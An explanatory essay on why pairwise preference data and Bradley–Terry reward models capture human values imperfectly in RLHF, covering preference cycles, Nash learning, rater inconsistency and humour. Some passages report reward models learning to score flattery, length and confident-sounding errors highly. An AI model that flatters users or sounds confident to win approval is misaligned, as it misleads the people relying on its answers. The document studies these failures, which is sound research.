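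Fang and colleagues explain that *n* jokes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own probability, but the model has only *n* − 1 score gaps to work with. For ten jokes, it must derive 45 probabilities from nine numbers. This also makes the model useful, because raters cannot compare every pair and the scores provide estimates for the rest. A developer would rarely notice if those estimates were wrong. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets usually contain just one comparison of any two answers, which is too few to show how often people would choose each.

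### Circles and Nash learning

Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have circular preferences, but developers can also produce them by pooling rankings from several people who are each consistent. If one rater ranks three jokes A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A.

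Language models that stand in for raters produce circles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports them in 4.7 per cent of the testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Chance alone produces some circles under the Bradley–Terry model, so these rates do not refute it. A rater who followed the model exactly and compared each pair of the three jokes above once would produce a circle about 11 per cent of the time. Only repeated comparisons of the same pairs can distinguish a stable circle from inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a language model's circles come from mixing several coherent orderings.

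*Nash learning* handles circles by giving up the single score. Developers train a preference model that takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer one of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a type called the general preference model, which gives each answer several numbers and combines two answers' numbers into a comparison *s* that changes sign when the answers swap places:

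$$s(y, y') = -s(y', y)$$

Two numbers per joke are enough to represent a cycle of preferences among three jokes. If the numbers are coordinates that place A, B and C clockwise at equal distances around a circle, and *s* is positive (meaning the first joke wins) whenever the second joke is a third of a turn clockwise from the first, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Without scores there may be no best answer, so training needs a different goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) set up a game in which two language models each try to write answers that people prefer to the other's. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to diffusion models, a type of model often used to generate images, writes the quantity at stake as

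$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \tau D(\pi_1) + \tau D(\pi_2)$$

The first term is how often people prefer the first model's answers to the second's. *D* measures how far a model has drifted from its starting point, and τ sets how heavily that drift is penalized, much like β in ordinary RLHF. The first model is trained to increase *J* and the second to reduce it. They settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own answers. If we ignore the drift penalty, no rival can beat a model at equilibrium more than half the time. For the circle of jokes, the equilibrium is to tell each joke a third of the time.

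Nash learning and reward training can favour different models even when preferences are not circular. Suppose one model always writes jokes that score 2, while another writes jokes that score 0 on 60 per cent of attempts and 10 on the rest. The erratic model has the higher average score, 4 against 2, so reward training favours it. But people would prefer the steady model's joke in about 53 per cent of direct comparisons, so Nash learning favours the steady model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats such disagreements as a fault of scores, though someone willing to sit through a few flat jokes for one brilliant one might prefer the erratic model.

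The method also takes more computation. Scoring 64 answers takes 64 runs of a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs of a preference model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) stresses that the game also has to reach equilibrium quickly and tolerate noisy choices, because human data is expensive and inconsistent. An equilibrium that mixes answers suits humour better than ethics, since few people would object to a model that varies its jokes at random, but many would object if it varied its verdict on the same moral question.

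### Two bad jokes

Nash learning still relies on comparisons, so it does not measure whether the winning answer was any good. The same is true of the Bradley–Terry model, and Lambert called such models "entirely relative" on his blog, Interconnects. Two good jokes with scores of 5 and 4 produce the same prediction as two bad ones with scores of −4 and −5, since the gap is 1 in both cases. *Poolwise* (2026) states the general result that adding any constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking unchanged, even if the constant is different for every prompt.

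The lack of a fixed zero point for rewards is mostly harmless in training. Adding 10 points to every answer to a prompt does not favour any of those answers over the others, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that such constants do not change which of two models has the higher average reward. The missing zero matters when a system has to decide whether an answer is good enough to show, or whether to try again or give up. A developer who sets a minimum score for this decision may be relying on a number that the comparisons did not determine.

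Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compared answers from two anonymous models, let visitors vote that both answers were bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Visitors chose that option about 17 per cent of the time. An interface that forced a choice would have recorded a winner in each of those cases.

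One remedy is to let raters reject every answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds a "none of these" option and fixes its score at zero, so that a positive score means an answer is better than nothing. The standard that zero represents varies by prompt, because people tolerate more faults in some kinds of answer than in others. The method also relies on Luce's axiom, which can fail when options are similar.

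Another approach is to label answers as good, normal or bad as well as comparing them, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does. The labels barely changed the reward models' overall scores on standard benchmarks. Scores fell by up to 0.3 points for three sizes of model and rose by 0.7 for the largest. But these benchmarks mainly test whether a model can pick the better answer, so they are a poor test of whether it has learned what counts as good.

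People's standards change over time, which makes absolute labels drift in a way that comparisons largely avoid. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5 per cent in 2023 to 23.3 per cent in 2024. The same visitors became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. A "bad" from 2023 therefore doesn't mean the same as a "bad" from 2024. But "better" kept its meaning, since the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024. Developers can correct for the drift by having people keep judging some unchanged models as a reference. When the researchers applied this correction to votes on other models, the average rise fell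 from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### How much better

The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two answers' scores from how often people choose each answer. The gap is meant to show how much better one answer is, but people can agree unanimously about a trivial difference. Whitfill and Slocum give two examples. In one, the worse answer differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other, it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the model assigns both pairs the same gap.

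Thurstone noticed a version of this problem in the 1920s. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, of increasing quality, where people's impressions of the better specimens vary more. People prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B 71 per cent of the time, yet on Thurstone's scale C is one and a half times as far from B as B is from A. The percentages are equal because the greater variation in people's impressions of C offsets the greater distance. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate spread for each item, so it would make the two gaps equal.

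Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend reward models by arguing that they only need to put answers in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, but not for training. Training adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts at once, so an improvement on one prompt can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 examples through a run of DPO, the method that trains directly on rankings, and found that the loss on 27 per cent of them ended higher than it began.

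They also prove that no method can always make these trade-offs correctly from rankings alone. Two models might differ on two prompts, with one giving the better medical answer and the other writing the better joke. If one developer cares more about the medicine and another about the joke, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt, their rankings will be identical. Any training method that sees only the rankings must then pick the same model for both developers, which will be wrong for one of them. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and a developer who knows that medical prompts matter more can give them extra weight.

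Graded choices are the easiest way to collect some of the missing information. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. Statisticians have had versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for ties since the 1960s. However, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces the grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. Ties are also ambiguous, since both answers could be excellent or both could be terrible, and the step from "better" to "much better" may differ in size between raters and prompts.

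Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure how much better one answer was than another, which a ranking does not record, by asking five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and it took them roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. In one experiment, a rater's judgements on three prompts determined how far to favour one of two models, and the rater was then asked directly which model was better. Training on the amounts favoured the model the rater chose in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for DPO. A full language model trained on the amounts matched raters' choices about as often as one trained with DPO (51.6 per cent against 51.1). It did better on pairs where raters had named large sums (56.7 per cent against 52.8 when weighted by the sums) and worse on matters of style.

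This is fairly good evidence that people can report how much they care about an improvement. But the raters never had to pay, and people's answers about hypothetical payments do not always match what they do when the payment is real. Measuring the strength of preferences also does not recover the zero point. *ResponseRank* (2025), another method for learning how strong preferences are, still allows all the scores to shift up or down by the same amount.

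Combining comparisons with absolute judgements can recover both the average quality of an answer and the spread of opinion about it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two fixed thresholds are enough if impressions of an answer follow a bell curve. For example, suppose 84 per cent of judgements put a joke above "acceptable" and 50 per cent put it above "excellent". Its average quality is then at the "excellent" threshold, and its standard deviation is the distance between the two thresholds, because 84 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below the average. This method requires raters to apply both thresholds consistently, and the Chatbot Arena votes suggest that they don't do so for long.

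### The missing reason

A rater may have chosen a joke because it was clever, because it was short or because the other one was cruel. The Bradley–Terry loss treats all of these choices alike, so the reward model has to infer the reason from what the chosen answers in many comparisons have in common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. If most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed and polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere, even on prompts where they did not affect the choice. This may be why the summary reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested overrated length.

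Raters can write down their reasons, or they can score each quality separately and developers can combine the scores in a weighted sum, as with a rubric. Suppose one joke scores 8 for wit and 2 for kindness, and another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the kinder joke wins by 5.5 to 5. If wit counts for 70 per cent, the wittier joke wins by 6.2 to 5.3. The separate scores record the trade-off between wit and kindness, which a single ranking leaves out, and developers can change the weights without collecting new data. Some developers keep a separate score for safety for this reason.

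Separate scores take longer to collect, and Lambert says that developers seldom make extensive use of richer feedback such as written critiques. Someone also has to choose in advance which qualities to score. The study by Spangher and colleagues suggests that any such list for fiction will miss much of what readers respond to. An overall choice reflects those unlisted qualities without identifying them. Someone also has to decide how much weight each separate score gets, which raises the question of whether correct weights exist.

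### Options that a person cannot compare

A person choosing between a career in law and one in music may find neither better, without thinking them equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that distinguishes this from a tie. If the two careers were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary in law, would make it the better choice. But many people would still be unable to decide even with the higher salary. Raz called such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang argues that they can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity.

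The same test works on jokes. People comparing a pun, a slightly improved version of it and a long satirical story might prefer the improved pun to the original 95 per cent of the time but split evenly between the story and either pun. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the original pun and the story are evenly matched, the improved pun should also beat the story 95 per cent of the time. The model's best fit to all three comparisons predicts that the improved pun beats the original 79 per cent of the time, rather than 95, and the story 66 per cent of the time, rather than 50.

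Most studies make raters choose between two options even when they cannot compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this is a flaw in the whole procedure. Forced choices between incomparable options can make a rational person look inconsistent, and a reward model will treat the pattern as noise. The paper proposes letting raters say that they cannot compare two options, and replacing the single score with several. One answer would count as better only if it was better on all of them.

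*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and that this is a fact about the values, not a result of ignorance. If he was right, no single utility function can represent human values completely, because a function that gives every outcome a number puts all outcomes in one order. His premise is disputed. Someone who thinks that, of any two options, one is always at least as good as the other, even when people cannot tell which, can accept every case above and still believe in a single scale.

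Even if Berlin was right, a model asked for a joke has to tell one, and when neither of two jokes is better, either will do. What a ranking leaves out matters more in ethics, where a person may want to hear that a choice is hard. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang proposes that a machine faced with such a choice should stop and wait for a human, but does not explain in technical detail how a machine would recognise one. A reward model offers little help, because equal scores for two answers could mean that they are equally good, that people cannot compare them or that people disagree about them.

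### What a reward function cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward function. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward at each step. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and the state that follows. A designer can specify a task as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a partial ranking of ways of behaving, or a partial ranking of the paths an agent might take. Each kind includes tasks for which no Markov reward makes the agent's total reward match what the designer wants.

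Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. An agent that moves left from a given square gets the same reward whether it has been moving left all along or has just turned. The proof assumes that the agent follows fixed rules, that neither its actions nor its rewards are random, and that the designer cannot change the description of the states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) emphasises the last condition. If the state also recorded the agent's first move, the reward could depend on whether the agent had kept to that direction. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function whenever one exists.

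The theorem does not rule out a reward function that ranks jokes. A reward model for text normally scores a complete answer together with its prompt, so no relevant history is missing. Any ranking of a finite list of answers to one prompt can be turned into scores by giving the worst answer 1, the next worst 2, and so on.

But another example in the paper does apply to qualities that depend on several answers together. An agent passes through two states and must take each of two actions exactly once, in either order. The states could be two requests for a joke, and the actions two jokes. The designer wants the model to tell a different joke each time and does not mind which comes first. If both orders earn the highest possible total, each joke must earn the highest possible score on each request. Telling the same joke twice then earns the same total, so the scores do not discourage repetition.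 Raters who judge one answer at a time cannot correct this, however carefully they choose. They would have to compare whole sets of jokes, or the reward model would need the language model's earlier jokes as input.

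## Whether a preference expresses a value

Suppose a writer asks a language model to review her short story and gets two reviews to choose between. One praises the story warmly, and the other says that the second half drags. She picks the first because it is nicer to read, although she would sincerely say that she wants honest criticism. Her ranking may be consistent, but a reward model trained on it will score praise above honesty.

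### Choice, preference, value and welfare

The writer's *choice* is her click, which a computer can record. Her *preference* is that she likes the first review more than the second, or judges it to be better. A click usually indicates a preference, but she might have clicked on the first review only because it was on the left. Honesty is one of her *values*, a standard she uses to judge reviews and would offer as a reason. Her *welfare* is how well her life goes. The critical review probably serves her better if she is about to send the story to a magazine, but the praise might serve her better if criticism would make her give up writing.

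*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that misses its user's values by following the user's past choices. A student asks for more time to finish a thesis after a family emergency. The supervisor has refused such requests before, so the assistant politely refuses this one in the supervisor's name. But the supervisor would have agreed, because in a case this serious they value care for the student more than consistency. The paper defines values as guiding a person across many situations, while a preference only ranks particular options based on those values and the person's goals.

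Preferences can also conflict with welfare. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who want a chatbot to behave like a human despite evidence that this can harm users.

Research on aligning AI with human values often ignores these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 such papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, while 82 per cent treated preferences as a substitute for them. They found the papers by following citations of four well-known works on learning from human feedback, including one by Christiano and colleagues and one by Ouyang and colleagues, so their sample was bound to contain many papers about preferences. The readers also disagreed on whether a paper defined values in about a quarter of cases. Even so, the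 figures are high enough to show that the substitution is routine in this literature.

### One ordering for everything

Economists made the same substitution long before AI researchers did, and Amartya Sen criticised it in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Economists assigned each person a single ordering of the available options and expected it to describe what the person chooses, what benefits them and what they think ought to happen. Sen doubted that one ordering could describe all three.

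He illustrated the problem with a joke about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, because he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of good manners, so it would be wrong to infer from that choice that he likes small apples.

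Sen separated two ways of caring about other people. If the thought of someone's torture makes you ill, you have a selfish reason to stop it, and Sen called this *sympathy*. He called it *commitment* when you think the torture is wrong and would act against it even if doing so left you worse off. A person who acts from commitment knowingly picks an option that is worse for her, so her choices don't measure her welfare.

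He suggested that a fuller account of a person would include a ranking of possible rankings. The writer currently ranks praise above criticism, but she might think better of herself if she ranked them the other way round. RLHF records only the first ranking. Paid raters' choices are also harder to interpret, because they often follow their employer's guidelines. The InstructGPT raters, for example, changed their priorities when their instructions changed. Their choices may have expressed a commitment to doing the job properly more than any taste or value of their own.

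### An argument against preferences as values

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, develop these doubts into a case against building AI systems around preferences. The part that concerns values has roughly this form:

1. A preference is only an ordering of two options. It marks one as better without specifying in what way.
2. People form preferences from reasons. For instance, someone decides to watch a film because she judges it artistic enough to be worth her time.
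3. These reasons involve concepts with content of their own, such as humour, beauty, honesty and health.
4. The ordering leaves out which concepts a person applied and how she weighed them.
5. What the person would endorse in a new case depends on those concepts and weights.
6. Therefore, a system that learns only orderings is unlikely to handle new cases in ways the person would endorse.

The third premise relies on an idea that the philosopher Bernard Williams made famous in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage *thick* because they both describe and evaluate. The facts of a case determine whether an act was brutal, and calling it brutal also gives a reason against it. "Good" and "better" are *thin* because they evaluate a thing but barely describe it. Tan and colleagues treat humour as a thick concept and preference as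 a thin one.

Williams also thought that people had to understand a thick concept's evaluative point to apply it reliably to new cases. Acts of cowardice, for example, share no physical feature that a stranger could look for. But he accepted that an outsider could understand that point, and so anticipate how a community would use the word, without sharing the community's values. This distinction matters for reward models, which only need to predict how people would apply "funny" or "cruel".

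The last step is the weakest, because reward models don't learn only from orderings. A reward model starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about what is funny and what is cruel. Tan and colleagues accept that language models may have learned roughly what many evaluative concepts mean this way. If so, the rankings only have to indicate which of these concepts matter and by how much. That is still difficult, since the writer's click could reflect a taste for flattery, warmth or short reviews, but it is much easier than learning the concepts from scratch.

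Tan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. The writer first *evaluates* each review by separate standards, such as honesty and encouragement. She then *commensurates* the standards, weighing them against each other in the circumstances, if she can. Finally, she *decides*. RLHF records only the decision. A model that represented all three stages could give honesty more weight for a final draft than for a first attempt, and the writer could object to the weights.

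Tan and colleagues still see a use for learned rewards. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do mathematics homework, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or correctness against length, and a single score can represent the result. Similarly, a rater who judges how well an answer follows its instructions is judging how good it is as an answer of that kind. Tan and colleagues object to treating such judgements as a guide to what is good for a person across contexts and over years. For a general assistant, they would replace individual preferences with standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on. Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular answer meets those standards, and one obvious way to do that is to ask people to compare answers.

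### In defence of choices

A choice can be good evidence of a value without being the value itself. Hegemann and colleagues insist on this distinction, but they also say that preference judgements can provide evidence about values. The writer may pick the flattering review when she is tired and the honest one on most other days. Over many choices, the effects of tiredness and mood largely cancel out, so the overall pattern reflects the standards she usually applies.

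People are also better at choosing than at explaining their choices. The study by Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria missed a large part of what readers responded to in fiction. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to explain what they liked and disliked about each poster in a set, then let all the students choose one to take home. Most students in both groups took a reproduction of a painting, but those who gave reasons were more likely than the others to take a humorous poster. Three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others. Asking people directly about their values, as critics of preferences sometimes recommend, could therefore give a less accurate picture than watching them choose.

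When asked directly, people also tend to say that every desirable quality is important. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how important various qualities were in a language model, and factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Such similar ratings don't help a developer decide between a fluent answer and a more factual one, whereas asking people to compare the two answers makes them choose.

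The same people then talked to language models, rated the answers and explained how much each quality had influenced their choice. These explanations correlated only weakly with what they had said in the survey. This could mean that people don't know what they value until they see examples, as a defender of rankings might argue, or that they failed to apply their values when they chose, as a critic might reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may also have affected the correlation.

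Even if rankings capture values imperfectly, they may still be the best method a developer has. Hand-written formulas do worse at summarising, and written principles depend heavily on who interprets them.

This is a strong defence, but it assumes that the errors in people's choices are mostly random. Averaging removes one person's slips but keeps any mistake that most people make. If most writers click on the flattering review, more clicks will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score flattery highly.

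People's inability to explain their choices is also ambiguous. They may have knowledge they can't put into words, or they may have been influenced by something unrelated to quality. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and virtually all of them denied that position had affected them.

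### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers met this problem decades before RLHF. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart, whereas they should have agreed less if people had gradually been changing their minds. On the role of government in housing and electric power, Converse found that the pattern fitted a public in which a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin.

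An answer from somebody who has no opinion is a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change considerably when "don't know" is an option. A rater who must choose between two answers about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position, especially if the interface does not allow ties.

The political scientist Christopher Achen pointed out in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern among people whose views never change, so unstable answers do not prove that people lack opinions. If someone reads "should the government leave housing to private business?" slightly differently each time, her answers will vary, and they will vary as much after two years as after four. Clearer questions would solve this problem, but they would not stabilise the answers of a person with no view.

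### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that two reasonable ways of asking about the same preference could give opposite answers. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% chance of $16 | lose $2 | $3.94 |

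Many people chose a safe bet over a risky one, but put a higher price on the risky bet when they were asked what each was worth. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later observed the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. They argued that people who set a price start from the size of the prize, because both are sums of money, whereas people who choose between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning.

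Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concluded that people often don't have a preference until they are asked for one. They then construct it from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so a *constructed preference* is sensitive to wording and context. A rater might therefore pick one joke in a direct comparison and still give the other a higher mark out of ten. Neither method would be better evidence of what the rater really thinks.

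Tan and colleagues also say that people construct their preferences, but they mean that people build them from reasons and values, as developers would hope. Construction is a problem only when people base their preferences on accidents of wording or layout. A rater who has never considered whether a joke about funerals is acceptable, and decides on the spot by thinking about grief and tact, has constructed a preference that expresses her values well.

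### Testing raters for consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. Preference datasets rarely include the same person's answers to the same question twice, so the researchers used two that come close. In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, people rated answers from 21 language models. In *PluriHarms*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

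Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

Both figures are uncertain, and the true rate in PRISM could be far above 19.9 per cent. In an appendix, the rate is 54.9 per cent for a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same level of similarity. That is closer to the typical PRISM rater's own rate, which is 56.4 per cent in the main text.

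The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. One of the four consists of a general description of children tormenting a cat and a request for graphic detail. By the definitions in the appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases a rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

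The other three pairs provide a fairer test because both prompts supposedly ask for the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, the equivalence of these prompts is debatable, and a single researcher decided it. For example, in a pair about finding weaknesses in software, one version asks for "detailed steps" and the other specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses.

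#### The "Hello" ratings

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where a person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44. In the most striking case, a person wrote "Hello" and gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four more cases to carelessness or confusion, such as a score of 47 for a reply that just repeated the prompt. They judged that only one case reflected a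 real but unsettled opinion.

The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among raters in general. They also depend partly on how the researchers identified non-attitudes. The researchers used that label when they could think of no plausible preference a person might have about the content, so it covered all 18 greetings and similar exchanges. They acknowledge that other people might have classified the cases differently, and that an unstable preference and a missing one can look exactly alike.

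PRISM's design suggests other explanations too. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number it produced. A participant could reasonably consider a stock greeting perfect as a greeting but nearly worthless as help. After the first exchange in each conversation, participants also rated two answers from the same model together. The model may well have responded to "Hello" with the same words both times, so some of the repeated ratings may come from a single screen. A participant who expected the two answers to differ may have moved the sliders apart.

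#### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on what is harmful. For each rater in PluriHarms and each theme, such as privacy, they divided the spread of the rater's scores within the theme by the spread in random sets of the same rater's scores. They counted a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and they report that removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

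According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Using only the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11 per cent), and using only the less consistent ones reversed it on 11. Together these make 18.7 per cent, close to the published figure, so the effect of removing inconsistent raters may be smaller than it first appears.

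The ratio is also a flawed measure of consistency, because it may partly reflect whether people judge by severity or by topic. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so most themes contain both mild and serious requests. A rater who scores a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious one at 90 will have widely spread scores for that theme and so may count as inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy question 80 will count as consistent. People who react strongly to certain topics would also tend to give higher scores overall, which could explain the 13-point difference without any instability.

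The researchers argue that inattention cannot explain all the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the type of content. They accept that a more elaborate statistical model could allow for many kinds of noise, but point out that a rater with a non-attitude has no preference for the model to recover. They put the cost of testing for consistency at about $250 on a $5,000 job, if raters repeat 5 per cent of the items. But they admit that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

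The evidence shows that people's scores on a 100-point scale can change a great deal for no good reason. It is less informative about RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons, partly to avoid this problem.

### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants chose between two answers to a question they had asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer with access to the participant's personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent.

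People who had called one answer "much better" stood by it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for "slightly better". Because of this difference, the researchers used only the strong preferences to develop and test their reward model. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, and the 68 per cent figure has a margin of error of more than ten points. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so some of the other 24 may have become ties rather than reversals.

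If we ignore ties, two very different kinds of rater would agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time. One has a mild preference in every pair and chooses her favourite 80 per cent of the time. The other has a firm opinion on 36 per cent of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68 \qquad\qquad 0.36 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64) = 0.68$$

The first rater behaves as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the second resembles the public that Converse described. A third round of judgements would not distinguish them, because both would make the same choice all three times in 52 per cent of cases. A fourth round would help only slightly, because the first rater would make the same choice all four times in 41 per cent of cases and the second in 44 per cent. Finding out which description fits real raters better would take a much larger study.

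Random answers do limited damage to RLHF. If 36 per cent of raters firmly prefer joke A to joke B and the rest choose at random, A still wins 68 per cent of the time. The random answers make the gap between the two jokes' scores too small, but they don't change which joke scores higher. This is the strongest reason to think RLHF can work even if many answers are non-attitudes. It does not apply to errors that most raters make in the same direction.

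### Confidence and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found an error of this kind in the language models of that time. They asked crowd workers to score answers overall and mark specific faults, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes. Most of the faults had some effect on the overall score, but refusing to answer lowered it much more than factual mistakes did.

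The researchers then had models write answers in a more or less assertive tone. They checked the answers carefully for mistakes and compared their findings with the mistakes that crowd workers reported. The crowd workers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident.

These raters may have valued accuracy as much as anyone, but they had little time to check the facts, and a confident tone made mistakes harder to notice. Asking them again three days later might not have revealed the problem, because a rater who trusts a confident answer once may well trust it again.

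## Humour: predicting what people find funny

Humour is a favourable case for learning from choices because a person's reaction is close to what developers want to measure. A rater can easily be wrong about whether an answer is accurate, but it is hard to see how she could be wrong about whether a joke amused her. However, a joke that amuses one audience can bore another, and a model that is good at predicting which jokes people find funny may still write bad ones.

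### What the theories leave out

Most theories of humour start from incongruity. A joke leads the audience to expect one thing, breaks that expectation, and lets them find a second reading that makes sense of the surprise. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from The New Yorker, which prints a cartoon each week and invites readers to caption it. A man on an aircraft points at a giant amoeba in the next seat, and the caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The amoeba's presence on the aircraft is the incongruity, and the familiar complaint about passengers who take up too much room resolves it.

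In 2010, the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed a different condition, which is that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. Tickling, for example, is a mock attack, and it stops being funny if the attack seems real. This *benign violation* theory helps explain why a joke about a death can fail at the funeral and succeed years later. It also implies that what is funny depends on the listener, since people disagree about what is wrong and what is harmless.

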